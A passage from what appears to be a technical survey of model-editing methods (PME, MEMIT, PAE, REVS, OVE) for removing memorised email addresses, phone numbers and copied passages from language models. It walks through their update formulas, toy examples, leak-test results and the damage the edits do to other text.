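$$(W_0 + \Delta)(C_0 + K_1 K_1^T) = M_1 K_1^T + M_0 K_0^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $M_0$, which nobody knows. The update is therefore

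$$\Delta = (M_1 - W_0 K_1)\, K_1^T\, (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

The first bracket is the difference between the output the developer wants and the layer's current output. The key correlation matrix $C_0$ limits how much the edit changes the layer's other outputs. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly each neuron fires on ordinary text, and the other entries show which neurons fire together. The original training keys are unavailable, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$ from a sample of text and multiply it by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how much weight the edit gives to preserving old memories. Ruzzetti and colleagues use a random sample of Wikipedia.

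For a single prompt with key $k$ and gap $r$, the formula simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C_0^{-1} k)^T}{1 + k^T C_0^{-1} k}$$

Every neuron's output vector therefore moves along the same line, but by a different amount. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons that both have activation 1 on the private prompt and never fire together in the sample. Neuron 1 is very active on ordinary text and has a diagonal entry of 100, while neuron 2 is less active and has an entry of 1. Neuron 1's output vector changes by $0.005r$ and neuron 2's by $0.498r$. The edit is almost entirely to the neuron that is less active on ordinary text, although no step of the method selected it. The layer's output on the prompt changes by only about half of $r$, because the formula balances storing the new value against preserving the old ones.

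This protection covers only text that resembles the sample. If neuron 2 has low activations on Wikipedia but high activations on computer code, the edit will damage the model's predictions of code.

### Dividing the change among the layers

MEMIT spreads its change evenly over a few layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Its developers choose these layers beforehand by causal tracing, a test of which internal states restore a fact after the input is corrupted. Ruzzetti and colleagues skip the tracing because other researchers have found that it does not predict where an edit will succeed. They calculate a separate share of the change for each layer and prompt.

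They start from the residual stream as a sum of layer outputs and keep only the feed-forward part. Let $s_l$ be the running sum of the feed-forward outputs from layer 1 to layer $l$, and let $L$ be the last layer. The contribution coefficient $w_l$ comes from projecting each running sum onto the final one:

$$p_l = \frac{s_l \cdot s_L}{\lVert s_L \rVert^2}, \qquad w_l = \frac{p_l}{\sum_{i=1}^{L-1} p_i}$$

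The new value for layer $l$ is $w_l x^*$. Consider a model with three layers and a stream of two numbers, the score of the real address and the score of the dummy:

| Layer | Output | Running sum | Projection of running sum | Coefficient | Projection of own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | (2, 4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (4, −2) | (6, 2) | 1 | none | 0.5 |

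Layer 2 adds nothing in the direction of the final state, but it receives half of the edit because its running sum includes layer 1's output. Layer 3 supplies half of the final state and receives no edit. Ruzzetti and colleagues describe PME as editing all layers, but their printed algorithm stops at the second-to-last layer.

If the optimised state is $x^* = (0, 8)$, layers 1 and 2 should each output (0, 4). If they do, and layer 3 still outputs (4, −2), the final state is (4, 6), and the dummy wins by 2 points instead of 8. In a real model, the last layer's output would change too, because its input has changed.

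Running sums give later layers larger shares. If all 28 layers of GPT-J contributed equally, layer 27 would get 27 times the share of layer 1, and the last 13 of the 27 edited layers would get 72 per cent of the total. PME would then act mostly near the output, as DEPN does.

*Protecting the Privacy in Velvet with Model Editing*, a follow-up by the same group (Xompero, Ruzzetti and colleagues), describes the coefficient differently, as the projection of each layer's own output. In the example, that would move layer 2's share to layer 3. Anyone reproducing the results would need to check which version the released code calculates.

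Leaving out attention is also a rough approximation. When Ruzzetti and colleagues measured contributions in GPT-Neo 2.7B, attention and feed-forward blocks had about equal influence in the first 20 layers, and feed-forward blocks dominated only in later layers.

The evidence for the coefficient itself is weak. The group replaced it with a constant and found that larger constants changed the model's ordinary output more. But even the smallest constant they tried, 0.2, adds up to 5.4 over 27 layers, whereas PME's coefficients add up to 1. The test therefore shows that oversized edits do damage, but not that projection works better than giving every layer an equal share.

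There is also evidence against spreading an edit across layers at all. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, compared the share of an edit that MEMIT gives each layer with a change calculated separately for that layer. The further a layer was from the last edited one, the less its share resembled the change that would have worked best there. Updating only the first and last of the chosen layers, with separately calculated changes, improved performance by 35.59 per cent on average. Li and colleagues did not test PME, but it also copies a direction calculated at the top of the network into much lower layers. This mismatch may matter less for removing an address than for teaching a new fact, because removal only requires the model to get one character wrong.

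### Leaks before and after editing

Ruzzetti and colleagues collected 3,333 email addresses from the Enron messages, and 4,503 phone numbers and 4,550 URLs from web pages. All three sets come from the Pile, the public corpus used to train GPT-J and GPT-Neo. They edited the models using 200-token contexts, then attacked them with 50, 100 and 200 tokens of context and checked whether the real detail appeared in the next 100 generated tokens.

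They compared PME with three other methods. MEMIT received the same training prompts, with the nearest person's name marked as the subject of the fact. GRACE leaves the weights alone and stores a corrected layer output for each edited prompt. DeMem fine-tunes the model by reinforcement learning to paraphrase what it has memorised. Each cell gives the number of leaks with 50, 100 and 200 tokens of context:

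| Model and data | Unedited | PME | MEMIT | GRACE | DeMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, emails | 96 / 148 / 179 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 1 | 89 / 136 / 0 | 59 / 77 / 88 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, phones | 16 / 27 / 34 | 0 / 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 / 2 | 16 / 26 / 0 | 6 / 4 / 8 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, URLs | 53 / 74 / 75 | 11 / 15 / 16 | 30 / 25 / 11 | 53 / 70 / 5 | 40 / 56 / 56 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, emails | 176 / 246 / 286 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 1 | 156 / 207 / 2 | 77 / 96 / 102 |
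| GPT-Neo 2.7B, phones | 35 / 60 / 74 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 8 / 6 / 3 | 35 / 57 / 0 | 7 / 10 / 12 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, URLs | 74 / 100 / 106 | 7 / 8 / 6 | 35 / 25 / 13 | 74 / 93 / 9 | 56 / 63 / 61 |
| GPT-J 6B, emails | 353 / 476 / 537 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 313 / 386 / 7 | 25 / 33 / 33 |
| GPT-J 6B, phones | 99 / 125 / 161 | 1 / 3 / 5 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 99 / 121 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 5 |
| GPT-J 6B, URLs | 112 / 148 / 168 | 2 / 3 / 2 | 39 / 23 / 16 | 112 / 139 / 2 | 9 / 7 / 8 |

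PME removed 96 per cent of the leaks on average. It was weakest on URLs in the smallest model, where about a fifth of the leaks survived. GRACE stopped nearly all leaks at 200 tokens but very few at 50 or 100, which is why one should test more than the edited prompt. MEMIT did as well as PME on emails and slightly better on GPT-J's phone numbers. PME's clearest advantage was on URLs with the shorter contexts.

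Contexts of all three lengths end at the token just before the private detail, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who knows the first few letters of an address and includes them in the prompt. PME may not stop that attack, because it chooses its keys only at the last token before the address begins. Greedy decoding also makes the test more lenient.

Ruzzetti and colleagues also tried prompts that only name the person. With four such templates, the unedited GPT-J produced 101 correct email addresses. It produced none after PME and 12 after MEMIT. The template that worked best before editing imitates the header of a forwarded email, ending in "[mailto:", so it probably resembles many of the Enron contexts that PME had edited.

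When the group edited all three kinds of data in GPT-J together, 866 details in total, 5 leaks remained across the three context lengths after PME and 20 after MEMIT. The group reports 2,655 leaks before editing, but the breakdown adds up to 2,179. Unlike DEPN, PME did not get much worse as the number of secrets grew. Phone numbers leaked 2 times, compared with 9 when the group edited phone numbers alone. The counts are small, but they suggest that some of the protection comes from many edits jointly weakening the model's tendency to produce contact details.

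Most measures of general ability barely changed after the combined edit. Accuracy stayed the same on three multiple-choice benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, perplexity rose from 3.98 to 4.07 in one version and from 5.96 to 6.48 in another. On WikiText it rose from 10.88 to 10.89, but WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, the kind of text that $C_0$ specifically protects. The edited model also continued ordinary passages in words similar to the unedited model's, with BLEU scores of about 0.9. After MEMIT, the scores were 0.81 on books and 0.84 on Wikipedia.

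None of these tests measures whether the model can still produce an email address that should survive, such as a company's public contact. The published results therefore can't show whether PME makes the model complete "[mailto:" with a dummy address regardless of whose address is requested.

### Editing by name instead of by context

*Enhancing Data Privacy in Large Language Models through Private Association Editing* (Venditti, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method from the same group, Private Association Editing (PAE), which tries to break the link between a person's name and a detail. PAE uses a short card for each person, such as "The mail address of John Smith is", and edits the model so that it continues the card with a dummy value. It needs only the name and the detail, so someone without the training documents can use it.

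PAE uses MEMIT's update but shrinks large changes. If $v$ is the old value and $v^*$ the new one, it multiplies the change by

$$\frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert v^* - v \rVert + \lVert v \rVert}$$

If the old value has length 10 and the change has length 30, the factor is 0.25 and the change shrinks to 7.5. The scaled change is always shorter than the old value, however large the original change was.

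The two papers tested the same 537 leaked addresses in GPT-J, which makes it possible to compare the prompts as well as the algorithms:

| Method | Prompt used for editing | Leaks with 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 353 | 476 | 537 |
| PAE | Name card | 173 | 256 | 325 |
| MEMIT | Name card | 203 | 301 | 368 |
| MEMIT | Training context | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PME | Training context | 1 | 1 | 0 |

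With name cards, PAE and MEMIT leave between 49 and 69 per cent of the leaks. With the training context, MEMIT and PME remove nearly all of them. Some settings may differ between the papers, but the choice of prompt appears to matter far more than how PME weights the layers. In the 200-token attack, 325 of the 537 addresses (60.52 per cent) still leaked, though Venditti and colleagues report that percentage as the share anonymised.

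PAE left many leaks in place even with prompts that name the person, where one would expect it to do better. It stopped all 7 leaks from two of the templates, including one worded almost like PAE's own card, but 12 of 26 leaks remained with a third template and 46 of 68 with the one that imitates an email header, while PME stopped all the leaks from these templates.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information* (2026) describes another way data can leak, in which the attacker makes a generic request such as "please list some phone numbers" without naming anyone. Neither group of experiments included such requests.

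### A weaker result on an Italian model

Xompero and colleagues, who presented their follow-up at the Italian conference CLiC-it in 2025, applied PME to Velvet-2B, a model trained on Italian and English. They collected prompts that leaked email addresses and edited each context length separately, in batches of 16. They also estimated $C_0$ from Italian Wikipedia, English Wikipedia or both. With both, the results were:

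| Context | Prompts edited | Leaks before | Leaks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 83 | 75 | 7 |
| 100 tokens | 380 | 341 | 16 |
| 200 tokens | 34 | 31 | 16 |

With 200 tokens of context, half of the leaks survived even though the group tested the same prompts it had used for editing. Xompero and colleagues think this is probably because there were few addresses. That would fit the GPT-J result, in which editing more data removed more leaks, and it would be a problem for a company that receives deletion requests one at a time. The longer context could also be responsible, because the experiment changed the context length and the number of addresses together.

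After the 100-token edit, 151 of the 380 prompts still produced an email address, and 16 of those addresses were correct. Xompero and colleagues suggest that the other 135 were either made up or appeared later in the same training document. In the second case, the edit would have replaced one person's address with another's.

The language of the text used to estimate $C_0$ had little effect on the leaks, but it had some effect on the model's accuracy. With English text alone, accuracy on the Italian version of LAMBADA fell from 45.2 to 42.1 per cent after the largest edit. With Italian text, or text in both languages, it stayed at 45.2 per cent. A developer should therefore estimate $C_0$ from text in every language the model still needs to handle.

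### Training data and what the edit reveals

PME depends on the training text. A company that can search its corpus may still find a person's address in several documents and have to edit each context separately. Someone without access to the corpus can use name cards instead, but they work much less well.

A dummy address can reveal which prompts used to leak real ones. If the model answers most prompts with a plausible address but a few with mail@domain.com, an attacker who has an older copy of the model could try those few on it. A realistic random address would hide the edit better, but it might belong to a real person.

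Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, worked out which facts had been edited by comparing a model's weights before and after. Each row of a MEMIT update, once multiplied by $C_0$, is a combination of the edited keys, and a key depends mainly on the subject's name. An attacker can therefore calculate the key for each candidate name and check which keys fit the update. With three models and batches of 10 to 100 edits, this method found 93 to 100 per cent of the edited subjects.

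The attacker then looks for the question that the edited model now answers with unusual certainty, and asks the old model that question. In batches of 100 edits to general facts, the attacker's first guess was the original answer about a third of the time, and the top 20 guesses included it 74 to 81 per cent of the time. The attacker needed the weights of both models, as well as lists of candidate subjects and questions that included the right ones.

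Sun and colleagues did not attack PME, but it uses the same form of update as the methods they did attack. PME takes its key from the last token of a long context instead of from the name, so names should be harder to recover. An attacker who has the training documents could use their contexts as candidates instead. As a defence, Sun and colleagues mix the keys of unrelated decoy subjects into the update while keeping its effect on the real ones. In a batch of 100 edits, this changed the true subjects' average rank among the candidates from 51 to 394, and the edits worked as well as before.

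## Editing the output vectors of neurons to suppress copied passages

PME can replace an email address with mail@domain.com, but there is no standard placeholder for the next sentence of a novel. A developer usually wants the model to stop following the original text. REVS and Output Vector Editing (OVE) do this by editing the output vectors of selected neurons. REVS was designed for short secrets such as email addresses, and OVE for copied passages. Both lower the score that a neuron gives to one token of the text and are meant to leave the rest of its output vector unchanged.

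Because of superposition, zeroing the neuron also removes whatever it does for other text. Zeroing is also a weak way to suppress a token, because it only removes that neuron's contribution, and the model will still produce the token if attention and other neurons favour it. Editing the output vector can instead make the neuron push the token down, as it did for neuron 2 in the toy example of Anna's phone number. Hakimi and colleagues, who developed OVE, give an example from the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. Zeroing a neuron they had located left the model's continuation of "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a" unchanged, while editing the neuron's output vector changed it.

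### Lowering a token's rank with REVS

*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2025) first scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of a neuron's output vector with that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. It then ranks the tokens by score. A high rank for the target token means that the neuron promotes that token when active.

REVS targets only the two rarest tokens of a secret. An attacker needs the whole string, so spoiling one token is enough. In an address such as anna.kowalczyk@gmail.com, a fragment of the surname also occurs in far less other text than "gmail" or "com". For each target token, REVS works as follows:

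1. It goes through the layers in order and skips those where the target already ranks low.
2. In each remaining layer, it takes the 100 neurons most active on the prompt and picks those that rank the target highest, starting with five.
3. It changes each selected output vector until the target ranks between 30,000th and 45,000th in a vocabulary of about 50,000.
4. If the target still ranks too high in the layer's output or in the residual stream, it adds neurons, up to 30 per layer.
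5. It runs the model again before moving to the next layer.

The numbers are the settings that Hakimi and colleagues used when they reran REVS, mostly taken from its published configuration for GPT-J.

The third step needs a search because the token vectors overlap, so REVS can't lower one score without changing others. REVS first sets the desired change in the target's score to −10, uses the pseudo-inverse of the unembedding matrix to find the vector that comes closest to making only that change, and checks the target's new rank. If the target still ranks above the range, REVS multiplies the desired change by 1.3. If the target has fallen below the range, REVS multiplies it by 0.8. For example, if −10 moves the token only to 18,000th place, REVS tries −13 next, and then −16.9 if the token still ranks too high.

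The range has a lower limit as well as an upper one, probably because an attacker with the weights would notice a token at the very bottom of the ranking. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) simulated such an attacker by multiplying the model's intermediate states by the unembedding matrix and collecting up to 20 candidate answers. The candidates included the "deleted" answer 38 per cent of the time, even after an edit that stopped the model from outputting it.

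In the preprint *REVS* (2024), Ashuach and colleagues test REVS on GPT-J-6B and Llama-3-8B with attacks on the models' internals as well as their output. One attack collects the highest- and lowest-ranked tokens in every layer, another collects the tokens whose scores change most from one layer to the next, and a third repeats the search after inserting random characters into the prompt. The models had memorised the email addresses and URLs in the tests during ordinary training, but the group had to fine-tune them to memorise the synthetic social security numbers, so those results may not carry over to numbers learned in pretraining.

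Ashuach and colleagues report that, on all three kinds of data, REVS removed the targets and resisted extraction better than the methods they compared it with, while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

### Choosing neurons for a passage

OVE works on one position in the passage at a time. The model receives the original prompt and the passage up to that position, and the target is the next token of the original. OVE skips positions where the target is punctuation, a single letter or a common word such as "the".

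It first scores each feed-forward layer by how strongly the layer's output $m$ favours the target token $t$, compared with the token it favours most:

$$\text{LI}(t) = \frac{u_t \cdot m}{\max_w u_w \cdot m}$$

A layer scores 0.75 if it adds 3 to the target token's score and 4 to the score of the token it raises most. OVE keeps up to five layers that score above 0.2.

Within each of those layers, it looks for neurons that supply a large part of the residual stream. The measure comes from Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, who used it to trace which attention heads and feed-forward layers matter for a prediction. If $r$ is the stream after the layer and $a_i v_i$ is the neuron's contribution, the score is

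$$s_i = \max\big(0,\; \lVert r \rVert_1 - \lVert a_i v_i - r \rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. (OVE uses a tiny positive number instead of 0.) Suppose that $r = (4, -2, 1)$, which has a total of 7. A neuron contributing $(2, -1, 0)$ leaves a difference of $(-2, 1, -1)$, with a total of 4, so it scores 3. A neuron contributing $(-1, 0, 2)$ is at a distance of 8 and scores 0.

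This score doesn't involve the target token, so a neuron that helps with every sentence could score highest. OVE takes the top five neurons in each layer and keeps only those whose output vectors have the target among their top 50 or bottom 50 tokens. The bottom 50 count because activations can be negative, which reverses a vector's effect. This leaves at most 25 of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B.

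### How much of a requested change takes effect

For each selected neuron, OVE requests a change of $\delta$ in the target's score and no change in any other. It then finds the change $\Delta v$ to the output vector that comes closest, in the sense of the smallest total squared error over the whole vocabulary:

$$\Delta v = \delta\,(UU^T)^{-1} u_t$$

Here $U$ is the unembedding matrix with the token vectors as its columns, after subtracting the average token vector from each. This is the same calculation as REVS's pseudo-inverse, apart from REVS's handling of the final rescaling of the stream. The target's score actually changes by $c\,\delta$, where

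$$c = u_t^T (UU^T)^{-1} u_t$$

is always between 0 and 1. Hakimi and colleagues call $c$ the realised fraction. It depends only on the token and the unembedding matrix, so the neuron and the prompt make no difference to it.

In a toy model, the stream has two coordinates and the four tokens have vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Then $UU^T$ has 2 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere, and $c$ is 0.5 for every token. If a developer asks to lower the first token's score by 4, the change to the output vector that comes closest is (−2, 0). The first token's score falls by 2 instead of 4, and the second token's score rises by 2 because its vector points the other way.

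The realised fractions of the tokens always add up to the number of coordinates in the stream, which is 2 in this example. OLMo-7B has 4,096 coordinates and 50,304 token vectors, so the average realised fraction is about 0.08. The fraction is lowest for tokens whose vectors are short or point in directions that many other tokens share.

To compensate, OVE asks for far more than it needs. If a neuron raises the target's score, OVE requests a contribution of the opposite sign and 20 times the size. The requested change is then −21 times the original contribution, and the neuron ends up contributing

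$$(1 - 21c) \times \text{its original contribution}$$

With $c = 0.03$, 37 per cent of the neuron's original contribution remains, so zeroing the neuron would suppress the token more. The contribution changes sign at $c = 1/21$, or about 0.048. With $c = 0.2$ the factor is −3.2, so the neuron pushes the token down more than three times as hard as it originally pushed it up.

REVS partly avoids this problem because it checks the token's rank after each attempt and tries larger changes until the token has moved far enough.

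### Choosing positions in the passage

Editing only the first eligible position may not be enough, since a passage with a single wrong token still counts as reproduced. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *GSS*, found that memorisation is intermittent and depends on the token, so edits at some positions in a passage should achieve more than edits at others.

The full version of OVE, called OVE-MA for "multi-anchor", chooses several positions. For each eligible position, it works out the updates it would make, where an update is one change to one neuron's output vector. It then scores the position by dividing the total predicted fall in the target's score by the overall size of the change to the weights. A position with a predicted fall of 6 and a change of size 3 scores 2, ahead of one with a fall of 8 and a change of size 8, which scores 1. OVE-MA edits the highest-scoring position, rescores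 the remaining ones on the edited model, and repeats until it reaches a fixed number of updates.

For a single neuron, doubling the request doubles both the fall and the change, so the size of the request does not affect this score. The score therefore favours neurons with large activations, and tokens that respond well to small changes in the output vector.

### The 21-output recovery test

Hakimi and colleagues tested the methods on the 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduces in free generation, restoring the original weights after each passage. To avoid relying on greedy decoding alone, they generated 21 continuations of each prompt:

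- one by greedy decoding
- five by beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at every step
- five by sampling from the model's own probabilities
- five by sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens more strongly
- five by sampling only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability

They count a passage as recoverable if any of the 21 reaches a BLEU score of 0.75.

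| Method | Still reproduced by greedy decoding | Recoverable in 21 outputs | Updates per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVE, first eligible position | 41.01% | 63.56% | 2.81 |
| OVE-MA, up to 5 updates | 14.51% | 24.45% | 4.99 |
| OVE-MA, up to 20 updates | 1.10% | 2.05% | 19.41 |
| REVS | 12.62% | 32.02% | 376.01 |

REVS did slightly better than OVE-MA with 5 updates under greedy decoding, but clearly worse in the full test. The difference grew when the group generated 76 continuations for each of 100 passages. The share of passages that could be recovered rose from 25 to 29 per cent after OVE-MA with 5 updates, but from 28 to 42 per cent after REVS. A developer who checked only greedy output would have ranked the two methods wrongly. A determined attacker could also generate many more than 76 outputs.

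Beam search can recover a passage even when greedy decoding produces nothing. One variant of OVE promotes the end-of-text token. With this edit, greedy decoding stopped immediately on a passage from *Paradise Lost*, but beam search produced all 20 tokens of the original.

A successful edit often keeps a sentence's structure but changes its words. OLMo-7B has memorised the clause of the US Constitution that keeps earlier debts valid after "the Adoption of this Constitution". After OVE-MA with 5 updates, it instead generated a sentence saying that something before the Assignment "shall be as valid against the Assignee". The closest of the 21 outputs to the original had a BLEU score of 0.65, so the passage counted as suppressed, although a reader might still recognise the source.

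In the abstract of the paper's first version, from June 2026, Hakimi and colleagues reported that OVE suppressed up to 87.9 per cent of 6,831 mined sequences. That set included the candidates that later failed the free-generation check, so the results for the 634 confirmed passages are the ones to use.

The comparison with REVS is limited because Hakimi and colleagues ran REVS on one token at the first eligible position instead of on the two rarest tokens. OVE at that position left 63.56 per cent of passages recoverable, about twice as many as REVS did, so the advantage of OVE-MA comes from choosing several positions and not from a better edit at each one. The researchers also used 240 of the 634 passages to develop OVE and choose its strength of 20, but ran REVS with its published settings.

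### Zeroing and editing random neurons

The group ran two controls to separate the effect of neuron choice from that of the edit. The first zeroed the neurons that OVE-MA had selected. The second applied OVE's edit to the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers.

| Treatment | Recoverable in 21 outputs |
|---|---|
| OVE-MA, up to 5 updates | 24.45% |
| The same neurons zeroed | 71.92% |
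| Random neurons edited | 100.00% |

The random control shows that the selected neurons matter for the passage. DEPN's random control had a much larger effect, but it removed 200 neurons from a small model, whereas this control changed about five in a much larger model. Most random neurons are barely active on a given prompt, so editing a handful of them was very unlikely to suppress the passage. A stricter control would edit neurons that are as active as the selected ones but don't favour the target token.

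Zeroing the selected neurons had much less effect than editing them, partly because editing is a stronger intervention. At the most editable positions in OLMo-7B, the average realised fraction is about 0.23, and an edit at that level multiplies a positive contribution by −3.9, whereas zeroing only removes it. The result therefore doesn't show that OVE is more precise than zeroing.

OVE-MA with 5 updates made 91 per cent of its changes in the last eight of the model's 32 layers, and 44 per cent in the last layer alone. The lower layers may still detect the passage, as they may after DEPN's edits near the top of BERT. The recovery test checks only generated text, so it does not show whether an attacker who reads the intermediate states, as Patil and colleagues did, would still find the missing words.

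### Which tokens resist editing

If the realised fraction matters as much as the formula suggests, passages with a low fraction should survive editing more often. Hakimi and colleagues checked this on the 585 passages where OVE could edit the first eligible position. In the other 49, no neuron passed the vocabulary filter.

| Realised fraction | Factor applied to a positive contribution | Passages | Recoverable in 21 outputs |
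|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1 to −0.05 | 28 | 100.0% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | −0.05 to −1.1 | 106 | 86.8% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | −1.1 to −3.2 | 195 | 63.1% |
| 0.20 or more | −3.2 or lower | 256 | 43.4% |

The pattern fits the formula, although the groups also differ in their words, contexts and neurons. Even when the realised fraction was 0.2 or more, two in five passages were still recoverable, so a strong edit at a single position is often not enough to suppress a passage.

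Rare tokens are the hardest to edit. Across 2,494 positions in the 240 development passages, the correlation between a token's rarity and its realised fraction was −0.84. The group compared three ways of choosing a single position, each with at most five updates:

| Position edited | Average realised fraction | Recoverable in 21 outputs | Exact copy recoverable | Same-token damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
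| First eligible | 0.19 | 63.7% | 31.1% | 6.9% |
| Rarest token | 0.09 | 80.8% | 46.1% | 0.9% |
| Highest OVE-MA score | 0.23 | 50.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% |

Same-token damage is how often an edit spoils other text that needs the same token. Choosing the rarest token, as REVS does, causes very little of this damage but leaves four in five passages recoverable. REVS can use rare tokens because it keeps increasing the requested change until the token's rank falls. OVE fixes the size of the requested change in advance, so it needs tokens that are easier to change, and other text needs those tokens more often.

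The last row also shows why it is necessary to edit several positions. The model could still reproduce only 5 per cent of the passages word for word, but it could reproduce half of them almost word for word. Editing one position often changed a word or two, and the model then continued with the rest of the passage.

This trade-off would be worse for a phone number. Digits are common tokens, so OVE might suppress them easily, but every other phone number needs the same ten digits. Hakimi and colleagues tested only 20-token passages, which offer a wide choice of words.

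### Damage to other uses of the same words

To measure same-token damage, the group looked for unrelated sentences in which the correct next word was one that an edit had targeted. They kept the 35,065 cases that the unedited model predicted correctly and counted how many the edited model got wrong.

| Method | Same-token damage |
|---|---|
| OVE, first eligible position | 7.11% |
| OVE-MA, up to 5 updates | 19.31% |
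| OVE-MA, up to 20 updates | 53.34% |
| REVS | 4.06% |
| OVE-MA's neurons (5 updates), zeroed | 4.65% |

With 20 updates, OVE-MA suppresses nearly every passage, but the model then fails on more than half of these predictions. The predictions are easy, because the group chose contexts in which the unedited model gave the right word a high probability. In a sentence mentioning the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one edit with 5 updates reduced the probability of "de" after "Mishcon" from 93 per cent to about $10^{-25}$. The group picked this example because it was extreme, but an edited neuron that lowers a word's probability does so wherever the neuron is active.

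General tests barely show the damage because they contain few contexts where the edited words belong. After a single edit with 5 updates, accuracy on three benchmarks changed by less than 0.4 percentage points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by about 0.1 per cent.

Instead of suppressing the target token, an edit can make the neuron promote another one. With up to 5 updates, promoting the end-of-text token left 18 per cent of passages recoverable and halved same-token damage to 9 per cent, but in 90 per cent of cases the model stopped writing within 20 tokens. Promoting the model's next most likely token left 28 per cent recoverable, and in 9 per cent of cases the output repeated one token at least ten times. Promoting a row of asterisks left 99 per cent recoverable. For 97 per cent of the passages, REVS or at least one of three versions of OVE-MA (suppression, the end-of-text token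 or the next most likely token) prevented recovery, though this figure counts early stopping as success. Nobody yet knows how to predict which method will work for a given passage without trying them all.

### One hundred edits in a row

A company would apply its edits one after another and keep them all. Hakimi and colleagues simulated this by applying 100 edits to OLMo-7B in three different orders. Both methods worked reasonably well for up to 50 edits. By then, OVE-MA with 5 updates per passage had stopped the model from reproducing 92 per cent of the edited passages under greedy decoding, and had raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 16.59 by an average of 1.30. REVS had stopped reproduction of 88 per cent and raised perplexity by an average of 0.98.

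After 100 edits, OVE-MA left only 3.7 per cent of the passages recoverable in 21 outputs, compared with 26 per cent for REVS. But perplexity had risen by an average of 52.88, and accuracy on a question-answering test had fallen by 15 percentage points. With 20 updates per passage, the average rise in perplexity was 255. These averages conceal very different results for the three orders:

| Order | OVE-MA, up to 5 updates | OVE-MA, up to 20 updates | REVS |
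|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.51 | +8.14 | +2.47 |
| 2 | +107.65 | +747.42 | +2.60 |
| 3 | +49.47 | +9.94 | +1.24 |

Suppressing the same 100 passages can therefore leave the model almost intact or nearly useless, depending on the order. Some of the low recovery rate after OVE-MA must come from general damage, since a model that can no longer write ordinary text can't reproduce a passage. In the first order, where the 5-update model stayed almost intact, 9 per cent of the passages were recoverable, compared with 1 per cent in each of the other two orders.

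The sudden collapse may occur because OVE sets each request as a multiple of the neuron's current effect on the target. With a realised fraction of 0.2, one edit turns a contribution of 1 into −3.2. If a later edit selects the same neuron for the same token, it requests 20 times the new size, and the contribution becomes −15.4. A third edit would take it to −73.7. REVS stops once the token is within its target range, so repeated edits should not build up in this way. The group did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the total change to the weights. After 100 edits, this change was about four times as large with OVE-MA at 5 updates per passage as with REVS, which made far more updates. A developer who uses OVE-MA should measure perplexity after every few edits and keep earlier copies of the weights to return to.

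### Results on three other models

OVE-MA had no advantage over REVS on the other three models Hakimi and colleagues tested. The last column gives the average realised fraction, which is the number of coordinates in the stream divided by the number of token vectors.

| Model | Passages | OVE-MA, up to 5 updates | OVE-MA, up to 20 updates | REVS | Average realised fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
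| OLMo-7B | 634 | 24.5% | 2.1% | 32.0% | 0.08 |
| OLMo-1B | 205 | 90.2% | 84.4% | 36.1% | 0.04 |
| SmolLM-360M | 300 | 72.7% | 65.3% | 14.0% | 0.02 |
| Llama2-7B | 300 | 57.7% | 18.0% | 14.0% | 0.13 |

The percentages are the shares of passages still recoverable in 21 outputs. The two small models have a vocabulary about as large as OLMo-7B's but far fewer coordinates, so their average realised fractions are below the 0.048 at which OVE's edit starts to push a token down. This is probably one reason OVE-MA fails on them. It can't be the only one, because Llama2-7B has the highest average, yet OVE-MA with 5 updates left more than half of its passages recoverable. The group used the settings chosen for OLMo-7B throughout, and a strength above 20 might have worked better on the small models.

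On Llama2-7B, the result for REVS is less impressive than it looks because the edits also degraded the model. A single REVS edit multiplied perplexity on Wikipedia text by about 2.4 on average and lowered question-answering accuracy by nearly 9 percentage points, while OVE-MA with 20 updates raised perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent. The REVS settings came from GPT-J and required pushing tokens to between 30,000th and 45,000th place, but Llama2-7B has a vocabulary of only 32,000. When the group scaled the settings to the smaller vocabulary, REVS left 21.3 per cent of the passages recoverable, more than OVE-MA with 20 updates, and perplexity still rose by about 75 per cent. On the two small models, REVS was the better method by a wide margin, and a single edit raised perplexity by about 1 per cent or less.

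## Locating and editing toxic output

REVS and OVE both start from a token that the selected neurons should stop promoting. Abusive text has no such token, so a developer has to compare the model's internal activity on toxic and harmless text, or train a classifier to tell the two apart, and then look for the neurons or layers that differ most between them.

Measuring success also requires a classifier. In much of the work on toxic neurons, the language model continues text openings from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts, and a separate model scores each continuation from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic).

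### Finding neurons that promote abuse

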